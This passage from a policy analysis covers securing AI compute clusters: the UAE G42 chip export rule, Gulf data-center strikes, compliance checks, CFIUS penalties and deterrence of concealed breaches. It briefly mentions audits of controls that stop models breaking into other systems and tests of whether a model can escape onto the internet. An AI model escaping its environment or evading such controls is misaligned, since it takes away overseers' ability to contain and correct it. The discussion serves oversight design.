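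There is also some evidence that G42 has earned more trust. The Jerusalem Post, summarizing a Wall Street Journal report, says the CIA sent a veteran officer to Abu Dhabi in 2023 to assess the company's leadership, technology partners and security practices. Emirati officials also learned through the officer what changes Washington expected. G42 then reduced its ties to China and accepted more security requirements, and the operation reportedly helped ease suspicions. This is more persuasive than G42's own assurances, but the officer helped G42 satisfy Washington and so was not a wholly independent judge of the result.

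### The critics' case

Just Security's main objection is that the United States gave up control over computing power and got little in return. Its analysis found no new Emirati security commitments and no visible concessions on relations with China or Russia. It also warned that protecting model weights could become harder because American officials would have less visibility and legal authority.

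The objection is largely right about the rule itself, although the promise that Americans would own most of G42 could be a significant concession. The UAE may also have given private assurances. But Congress can't easily check a condition that only a few officials know about, and a later administration might not know to enforce it.

Members of Congress have asked for evidence that the risk of diversion has fallen. In an August letter, the Office of Representative Kamlager-Dove (2026) complained that the Commerce Department had loosened the controls without showing this. BIS's published explanation supports the complaint, since it describes the UAE's export controls in general terms and gives no inspection results for G42's data centers.

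Chris McGuire, a former US official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, objected to the July change because it could benefit China, according to The Edge Singapore. Chips that go to G42 are also unavailable to American data centers. BIS says the rule will not compromise the American buildout, but the rule does not limit G42's purchases, so whether BIS is right depends on how many chips manufacturers can make and whether Emirati investment adds capacity in the United States.

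Senator Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, objected on security and corruption grounds. In the committee's *Senator Warren Statement on Trump Administration's Removing Export Controls on AI Chips* (2026), she said that the Emirati royal behind G42 and MGX had secretly bought 49% of World Liberty Financial, the Trump family's cryptocurrency company. MGX also used the company's digital currency to invest $2 billion in the crypto exchange Binance, according to *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026). Warren called on Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to testify.

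Helberg had rejected a similar suggestion about the earlier chip approvals in February. He said the United States wanted to export AI chips anyway and that, as far as he knew, G42 had cut its ties to China. TNW notes that there has been no finding of improper conduct. The timing does not prove that the investments influenced the rule, but the investments make it harder to trust that officials would end G42's access for security reasons alone.

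In an August letter to the department, published by the Senate Banking Committee, Warren cited reports that the United States had intercepted communications about a Chinese plan to steal American technology through G42. She also cited a Politico report that officials had warned of major security risks before the White House went ahead. These reports do not necessarily contradict the CIA's more favorable assessment, because G42 may have sincerely broken with its Chinese partners and still be a target for Chinese intelligence, in which case the quality of its security matters more than its loyalty.

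BIS still has leverage, though critics sometimes write as if it had none. It can let the approval expire, take G42 off the list or put conditions on MGX's licenses. These powers will weaken as more chips arrive, and taking away an exemption is diplomatically harder than delaying a license. Just Security also expects Saudi Arabia and Israel to seek similar treatment, which would give BIS more exemptions to supervise.

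### The strikes on Amazon's data centers

Amazon is an American company under all four readings of the rule. In March 2026, during the war with Iran, drone strikes hit or damaged three of its facilities in the UAE and Bahrain. When Just Security published its analysis in July, Amazon's servers in the two countries had been offline since early March, and Iranian missiles had just hit the Bahrain sites again. Iran's Revolutionary Guard also released a video threatening the Stargate campus in Abu Dhabi.

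American ownership of G42 would not protect its data centers from drone attacks, and might make them more attractive targets. American investors would also bear more of the losses.

The war has weakened the economic case for building in the Gulf as well. Before it began, developers in the UAE needed about 22 months on average to connect a 100-megawatt data center, compared with two years in the United States. According to the same analysis, a six-month delay, a 10% rise in construction costs other than computing equipment, and war insurance at 0.5% of capital costs a year would probably push returns in the UAE below American ones. For the hypothetical $9 billion cluster, the insurance would cost $45 million a year. At the earlier figure of $75 million for each month of delay, opening six months late would cost another $450 million.

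A strike can also raise the risk of theft, because guards may evacuate, alarms may lose power, and repair crews may need to enter halls where only screened staff normally work. An export condition could require the operator to be able to erase its encryption keys remotely, account for every drive after an attack, and keep a second copy of important model weights outside the region. It could also limit how much critical computing goes into one area within range of Iranian missiles. The July rule requires none of these measures, even though BIS issued it four months after the first strikes.

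## Checking compliance and penalizing breaches

The July 2026 UAE rule contains few security duties for BIS to check. Where a government does impose such duties, it has to check whether the operator meets them. Under foreign-investment law, CFIUS can impose a measure only if it is likely to work, companies can show that they comply, and officials can monitor and enforce it. A lease that requires only "adequate security" would fail that test because an inspector would have no specific standard to compare the site with.

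| Method | What it can detect | What it misses | Who usually pays |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Self-certification | Gaps the company admits | Anything it hides or hasn't noticed | Operator |
| Incident reports | Breaches the operator has found | Undetected and concealed breaches | Operator |
| Outside auditors and monitors | Differences between written rules and daily practice | Anything outside the agreed scope | Operator |
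| Government inspection | Missing equipment, weak controls, staff who contradict their managers | Much of what happens between visits | Taxpayers |
| Attack tests | Weaknesses a skilled attacker could use | Patient insiders, and routes the testers don't try | Operator or government |
| Technical checks | Chips that have moved, unusual data flows | Who is really behind a customer | Operator and chip maker |

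### Self-certification

The cheapest check is to have an executive sign a statement each year that the company meets its conditions. In the United States, the False Claims Act helps enforce these statements. The government can recover up to three times its losses, plus penalties, from a company that knowingly makes a false claim for federal money, and a whistleblower who brings the case gets a share of the recovery.

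The Justice Department has used the False Claims Act against defense contractors that overstated their cybersecurity. In January 2021, MORSECORP, a Massachusetts contractor, gave itself 104 points out of 110 for compliance with NIST SP 800-171. In July 2022 a consultant told the company that its real score was minus 142, on a scale that goes down to minus 203. MORSECORP corrected the score in June 2023, three months after it received a subpoena. It settled in 2025 for $4.6 million, of which a whistleblower received $851,000. Raytheon and Nightwing, which had bought Raytheon's cybersecurity business, paid $8.4 million that year over allegations that an internal network used for 29 defense contracts lacked required protections.

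Whistleblowers started both cases. Prosecutors did not have to show that anyone had stolen data, so the act is useful against a careless company even if no theft has occurred.

However, the act suits grants and loans better than other kinds of support. It excludes tax claims, so it doesn't cover a lie told to obtain a tax credit. A tenant that pays market rent for federal land isn't claiming federal money, so prosecutors would have a harder case. An agency that leases land should write its own penalty for false certificates into the lease.

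### Incident reports

Defense contractors must report within 72 hours any cyber incident that affects protected information. A similar duty for AI clusters would need a definition of an incident. Office of Rep. Trahan's *The Frontier Act* (2026), a July bill, has a good one that counts unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights as a "critical safety incident", along with changing the weights or copying them out. Because access alone is enough, an operator could not delay its report until it had proof of theft.

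According to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026), the White House's AI task force also told AI companies in October to report incidents, although the task force was mainly concerned with rogue behavior by models.

Regulators depend heavily on what companies tell them. Colin Costello, who represented the intelligence agencies on CFIUS from 2016 to 2020, told MLex (2026) that companies themselves report most violations of their national security agreements, and that the government often forgives first offenders. Leniency encourages companies to come forward, but officials still learn mainly about breaches that a company has noticed and decided to disclose. Google took 19 months to find Linwei Ding's first uploads, so even an honest operator in its position would have had nothing to report during that time.

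### Outside auditors and monitors

An auditor checks whether a company complied during a set period, while a monitor works with the company continuously and reports to the government. GAO's 2024 audit *Foreign Investment in the U.S.* examined 19 CFIUS agreements, eight of which required the company to hire an auditor, a monitor or both. The company signs the contract and pays, but the agencies can reject a candidate and comment on the audit plan.

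Having operators hire and pay their own auditors saves public money, but an auditor who wants to be hired again has a reason to go easy on the operator. An agency could reduce this conflict by choosing the auditor itself, having the operator pay into a separate account, and receiving the findings at the same time as the operator.

The scope of the audit matters as much as the auditor's independence. At the hypothetical cluster, an auditor hired to check the landlord could confirm that all the doors are locked and all the cameras work without looking at the AI developer's remote logins.

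### The auditors promised under the White House accord

On December 3, 2026, the White House said that SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic had agreed to "hire an external auditor to monitor model safety" by December 31 (The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*). The companies also promised internal safety teams by that date and minimum internal standards by January 31, 2027. These commitments carry out an accord the six signed with President Trump in September. They are voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*).

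These audits will probably cover security only in part. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the outside auditor assesses whether a company's internal controls work. These controls are meant to monitor what models can do, including in cyberattacks and biological or chemical threats, and to stop models from breaking into other systems. Most security conditions instead deal with what outsiders might do to the model, and Mascellino lists no requirement on guards, staff screening, theft of weights or foreign owners.

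An auditor who tests whether a model can escape onto the internet would also examine some of the barriers that keep hackers out. A company could ask its auditor to do more than the accord requires.

Even a broad audit would leave out many landlords, including Amazon and Oracle, which own the clusters at New Carlisle and Abilene but are not among the six companies. A leasing agency therefore shouldn't accept an accord audit as evidence that a site is secure, though it could ask the auditing firm to check the building and staff as well.

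### Government inspection

Inspectors can see things that compliance reports leave out. CFIUS's *Annual Report to Congress* describes visits in which officials interview executives and ordinary staff, inspect records, and check who has access to rooms and systems. According to GAO, agencies also bring specialists, such as Navy engineers or Energy Department physicists. But officials normally agree on an agenda with the company beforehand, which gives a dishonest operator time to hide problems, so a lease should also allow unannounced visits.

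The agencies have few people for this work:

| Inspectors | Workload | Capacity |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CFIUS as a whole | 234 agreements and conditions at the end of 2025 | 40 site visits in 2025, down from 79 in 2024 |
| Defense Department officers for CFIUS | About 27 agreements each | A goal of no more than 15 each |
| Treasury staff for CFIUS | Many agreements that need a visit every year | A visit about every three years |
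| DCSA | More than 12,500 cleared facilities | 4,634 security reviews in fiscal year 2025 |
| BIS officers abroad | All controlled American exports, not only chips | About a dozen officers in 2025 |

The Defense Department and Treasury caseloads come from GAO's 2024 audit and may have changed. If CFIUS spread 40 visits a year evenly across its agreements, each would get one about every six years. Visits fell from 2024, but 40 is close to the average of 39 that MLex calculates for the four years other than 2024. A visit every six years is far too infrequent for an AI cluster, where an operator may replace most of the chips between inspections.

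GAO left the number of monitoring staff out of its report because Treasury considers it sensitive. Treasury's staff for CFIUS grew from 88 full-time positions in fiscal year 2023 to 122 in 2024, but these people also review new investments. Energy Department officials told GAO that they sometimes declined to lead the monitoring of agreements in their own area of expertise because they lacked resources, which is a bad sign for a department that wants to supervise data centers on four of its sites. In a letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2025), a senator asked GAO to examine compliance monitoring and staffing again, this time also covering agreements with foreign-owned defense contractors.

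In 2025, BIS had a single export control officer covering all of Southeast Asia and Australia. The UAE has its own officer. G42's 35,000 GB300 chips there would fill about 490 racks of 72, and at two minutes a rack, one person could count them in about 16 hours. But working out which customers used those chips, and who owned the customers, could take a team of analysts months.

### Attack tests

In an attack test, the operator or the government hires a team to break in. The team might send staff fake emails, copy an access badge or try to take over an administrator's account. Only a few managers know about the test, so guards and security staff behave as they would on an ordinary day. In 2024, for example, undercover federal investigators tried 27 times to carry prohibited items into federal buildings, and contract guards missed the items in about half of the tests.

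At an AI cluster, the team could try to steal a dummy file as large as the real model weights. The agency should record how long the team took to reach the file and how long the operator took to notice the attempt. The detection time is probably more useful, because the limit on outgoing data only helps if someone uses the extra time to stop the thief.

A failed test attack proves less than a successful one, because six testers working for a month cannot imitate the attacker that the SL5 draft assumes, which is 1,000 experts working for years. They also can't easily imitate an engineer like Ding, who had permission to read the files he took. The operator can reasonably pay for routine tests, but the government may have to supply the team for the most sensitive sites, because its hackers know techniques that commercial firms do not.

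### Checking where the chips are

A chip can help prove its own location. A trusted server sends it a random number, the chip signs the number with a secret key and sends it back, and the server times the reply:

maximum distance = round-trip time × signal speed ÷ 2

Signals travel through optical fiber at about 200 kilometers per millisecond. If a server in Abu Dhabi sends a message to a chip and gets a reply within 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,000 kilometers away. It cannot be in China, which is more than 2,000 kilometers from Abu Dhabi at its nearest point. A smuggler can make a chip seem farther away by delaying its reply, but can't make it seem closer by speeding up the signal. Nvidia built optional location software in 2025, starting with its Blackwell chips.

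The method fails if someone extracts the secret key and puts it in another device near the server. It also produces false alarms, because a broken chip fails to respond just as a smuggled one does, and hardware fails every day in large clusters. The operator would have to show an inspector the broken chips or proof that it had destroyed them.

Location checks also cannot detect remote rental, because a chip in Abu Dhabi returns the same response whoever rents it. BIS would still need customer records and logs for that.

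### What CFIUS has punished

From its creation in 1975 through 2022, CFIUS issued two fines. U.S. Department of the Treasury's *CFIUS Enforcement* lists seven more from 2023 and 2024. The nine add up to about $91 million, two-thirds of which came from one company. These are the cases with the clearest lessons for AI clusters:

| Year | Breach | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2024 | T-Mobile failed to prevent unauthorized access to sensitive data and reported some of it late | $60 million fine |
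| 2024 | Companies did not move sensitive assets into a protected subsidiary | $18 million fine, and the foreign owner agreed to sell its interest in the subsidiary |
| 2024 | Majority shareholders removed every independent director, which left the security director's seat empty | $8.5 million fine |
| 2024 | A filing included forged documents and false statements about where the money came from | $1.25 million fine, the maximum at the time |
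| 2018 | A company repeatedly failed to set security policies and file adequate reports | $1 million fine |

T-Mobile signed a national security agreement in 2018 as part of its merger with Sprint. It breached the agreement between August 2020 and June 2021, but CFIUS did not name the company until August 2024. T-Mobile said that technical problems had affected a few law enforcement requests for information (BNN Bloomberg (2024)) and that it had reported the problems promptly. CFIUS found that delays had held up its investigation.

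The $60 million fine is the largest that CFIUS has imposed, but the publicity may have hurt T-Mobile more. The fine was only about 0.3% of the $23 billion that Barnes Richardson, a law firm, gives as the value of the merger. T-Mobile's revenue in 2024 was about $81 billion, so it took in the amount of the fine in less than seven hours.

The $8.5 million penalty case most closely resembles the situation of an AI cluster with a foreign majority owner. The shareholders used an ordinary power, the right to remove directors, to disable the committee meant to oversee them. A lease could prevent this by requiring the security director to stay in place until the government approves a successor.

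Most breaches do not lead to a fine. CFIUS can send a letter that records the violation and may count against the company if it offends again. According to the U.S. Department of the Treasury, these letters generally go to first-time offenders whose mistakes did no harm and had little potential to. Recipients have included a company that failed to keep protected information on a separate network and another that failed to prevent unauthorized access to restricted intellectual property. Either failure at a training cluster could expose the model weights.

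Fines are also slow because every member of CFIUS has to agree to them. Officials told GAO that the lack of a written process for reaching agreement had delayed enforcement. Pillsbury notes that the report for 2025 discloses no fines, although CFIUS may have imposed some.

### From fines to eviction

| Penalty | Best suited to | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fine | Late reports, missed audits | A rich company can treat it as a cost |
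| Recovery of money | Lies told to get support, breach of a central condition | A tenant or chip buyer may have received no money |
| Loss of a license | Diversion of chips, refusal to admit inspectors | Leaves existing chips running |
| Removal of a person or investor | Misuse of access or influence | Cannot make them forget what they learned |
| Government step-in | An operator that can't or won't secure the site | Needs officials who can run it |
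| Lease termination | Deliberate, repeated breaches | Also hurts the government and innocent customers |

Recovering funds works best where the government has paid cash, as with the CHIPS Act's clawback of a company's full award. A land office or BIS has to rely on the other penalties.

In April 2018 the Commerce Department used the government's harshest penalty against ZTE, a Chinese maker of telecom equipment. It banned American companies from supplying ZTE for seven years because ZTE had lied about punishing employees involved in illegal exports to Iran and North Korea. ZTE stopped its main operations within weeks. President Trump then intervened, and the department lifted the ban in July. In return, ZTE paid $1 billion, put another $400 million in escrow, replaced its board and accepted a compliance team chosen by the department.

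The settlement was probably more useful than the ban. If ZTE broke the rules again, the department could take the escrow money without threatening the company's survival.

When a government steps in, it can also cause more disruption than officials expect. In September 2025 the Dutch government took the power to block decisions at Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chip maker in the Netherlands, because it feared that technology and production would leave Europe. China responded by restricting exports of Nexperia's chips, carmakers ran short, and the Dutch suspended the order in November. A narrower power would suit an AI cluster better. The government could temporarily appoint someone to control the encryption keys and the access list while the company kept running the machines.

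### A hidden breach at the hypothetical cluster

Suppose in 2029 the security manager at the 300-megawatt cluster discovers that an intruder has controlled a server holding model weights for six weeks. The lease requires a report within 72 hours. The executives expect a report to close the cluster for two months while investigators examine the machines. At the earlier figure of $75 million a month, this would cost $150 million. They have the server rebuilt, delete the alert and sign the annual certificate as usual.

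If they care only about the company's money, they will report the breach only when:

chance of discovery × chance that the government imposes the penalty × size of the penalty > cost of reporting

The next table compares three penalties for hiding the breach. A fine the size of T-Mobile's is less than one month's return on the cluster, but the government would certainly impose it. Termination could cost the company up to $9 billion, though somewhat less if it moved the chips elsewhere. Suppose the government would terminate in only one case in a hundred, because it would then lose the rent, anger the AI developer's customers and face years of litigation.

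The third option combines the fine with a one-year ban on a planned 100-megawatt expansion. The expansion would cost $3 billion, so at a 10% annual return the ban costs the company $300 million. The government would lose little by imposing the ban, since the existing cluster would keep running. Suppose the government imposes it nine times out of ten.

| Penalty for hiding | Size | Chance it is imposed | Expected cost at a 20% chance of discovery | At a 60% chance |
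| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fine | $60 million | 100% | $12 million | $36 million |
| Lease termination | $9 billion | 1% | $18 million | $54 million |
| Fine and expansion ban | $360 million | 90% | $65 million | $194 million |

Only the combined penalty at a 60% chance of discovery exceeds the $150 million cost of reporting. These probabilities are guesses, but they show why the threat of eviction may deter an operator less than a much smaller penalty that it expects the government to use.

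The agency can raise the chance of discovery by having security logs copied to an outside auditor as the system creates them. Deleting the alert on site would then not remove the auditor's copy. Rewarding whistleblowers would also help, because several people at the cluster must know about the rebuilt server.

The agency can also lower the cost of reporting a breach. If it let unaffected machines keep running during an investigation, reporting might cost $50 million. The combined penalty would then be enough to deter concealment even at a 20% chance of discovery.

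Executives also think about their own careers, so a rule that bars anyone who knowingly signs a false certificate from managing a supported site could influence them more than a fine that shareholders pay.

### Milestones before money or expansion

A penalty requires the government to discover a breach, prove it and decide to act. With a milestone, the operator has to prove that it complies before it gets the next payment or permission. Until then, the government only has to wait. For the hypothetical cluster, the stages might be:

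| Stage | What the operator must show | What it receives |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before construction | An approved design for barriers and data limits | Permission to build |
| Before training begins | Screened key holders, working logs and a passed attack test | Permission to run the first 100 megawatts |
| Before each expansion | A clean audit and an account of every chip | The next 100 megawatts |
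| After the last expansion | A clean audit every year | Part of a deposit |

The deposit is needed because milestones stop giving the government leverage once the operator has everything it wanted. If the operator deposited 1% of the construction cost, or $90 million, and got back a tenth each year, the government would keep some leverage for a decade. The same approach could work for chips sold abroad, with BIS releasing each shipment only after it had checked the previous one.

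If the agency is slow to approve a milestone, finished buildings could sit idle at a cost of $25 million a month for every 100 megawatts. The agency should therefore have a firm deadline for each decision and reduce the rent if it misses one. Automatic approval after a missed deadline would be simpler, but an understaffed agency would then approve sites that nobody had checked. Milestones can also be renegotiated, as when the Commerce Department dropped Intel's construction milestones when it converted the company's award into shares.

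### Publishing duties without site details

Outsiders such as engineers, journalists and most members of Congress can spot breaches and help with enforcement only if they know what a company has promised. The terms of the Gulf chip deals are unpublished, as is the White House's framework for testing advanced AI models. ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) argued that Congress needs the framework to write its own rules and that the public must be able to oversee the government's reviews. Critics quoted by Nolan (2026) also warned that secret rules could let officials quietly decide which companies get a head start.

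Publishing everything would help attackers, and companies may report fewer breaches if every report makes the news.

An agency could deal with both problems by splitting each agreement into a public list of duties and a confidential annex:

| Public duty | Confidential annex |
| --- | --- |
| Two people must approve every copy of the weights | Their names and the approval software |
| Copying the full weights off the site must take at least 180 days | The network layout and the devices that enforce the limit |
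| The foreign owner's director may not read security audits | The audits |
| The government inspects at least twice a year, once without notice | The dates and the inspectors' checklist |
| The operator reports unauthorized access within 72 hours | The contact details and the open investigations |

The agency's inspector general and the relevant congressional committees could read the annex, so that someone outside the agency could check that it matched the public duties. Otherwise, an undisclosed exemption in the annex would defeat the purpose of publishing the duties.

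Any annual figures on inspections and breaches should leave out weaknesses that the operator has not yet fixed. The agency could also withhold the names of companies that promptly reported a first breach and name those that hid one. CFIUS broke with its usual secrecy when it named T-Mobile. With a fixed rule, operators would know in advance that they would be named if they hid a breach.
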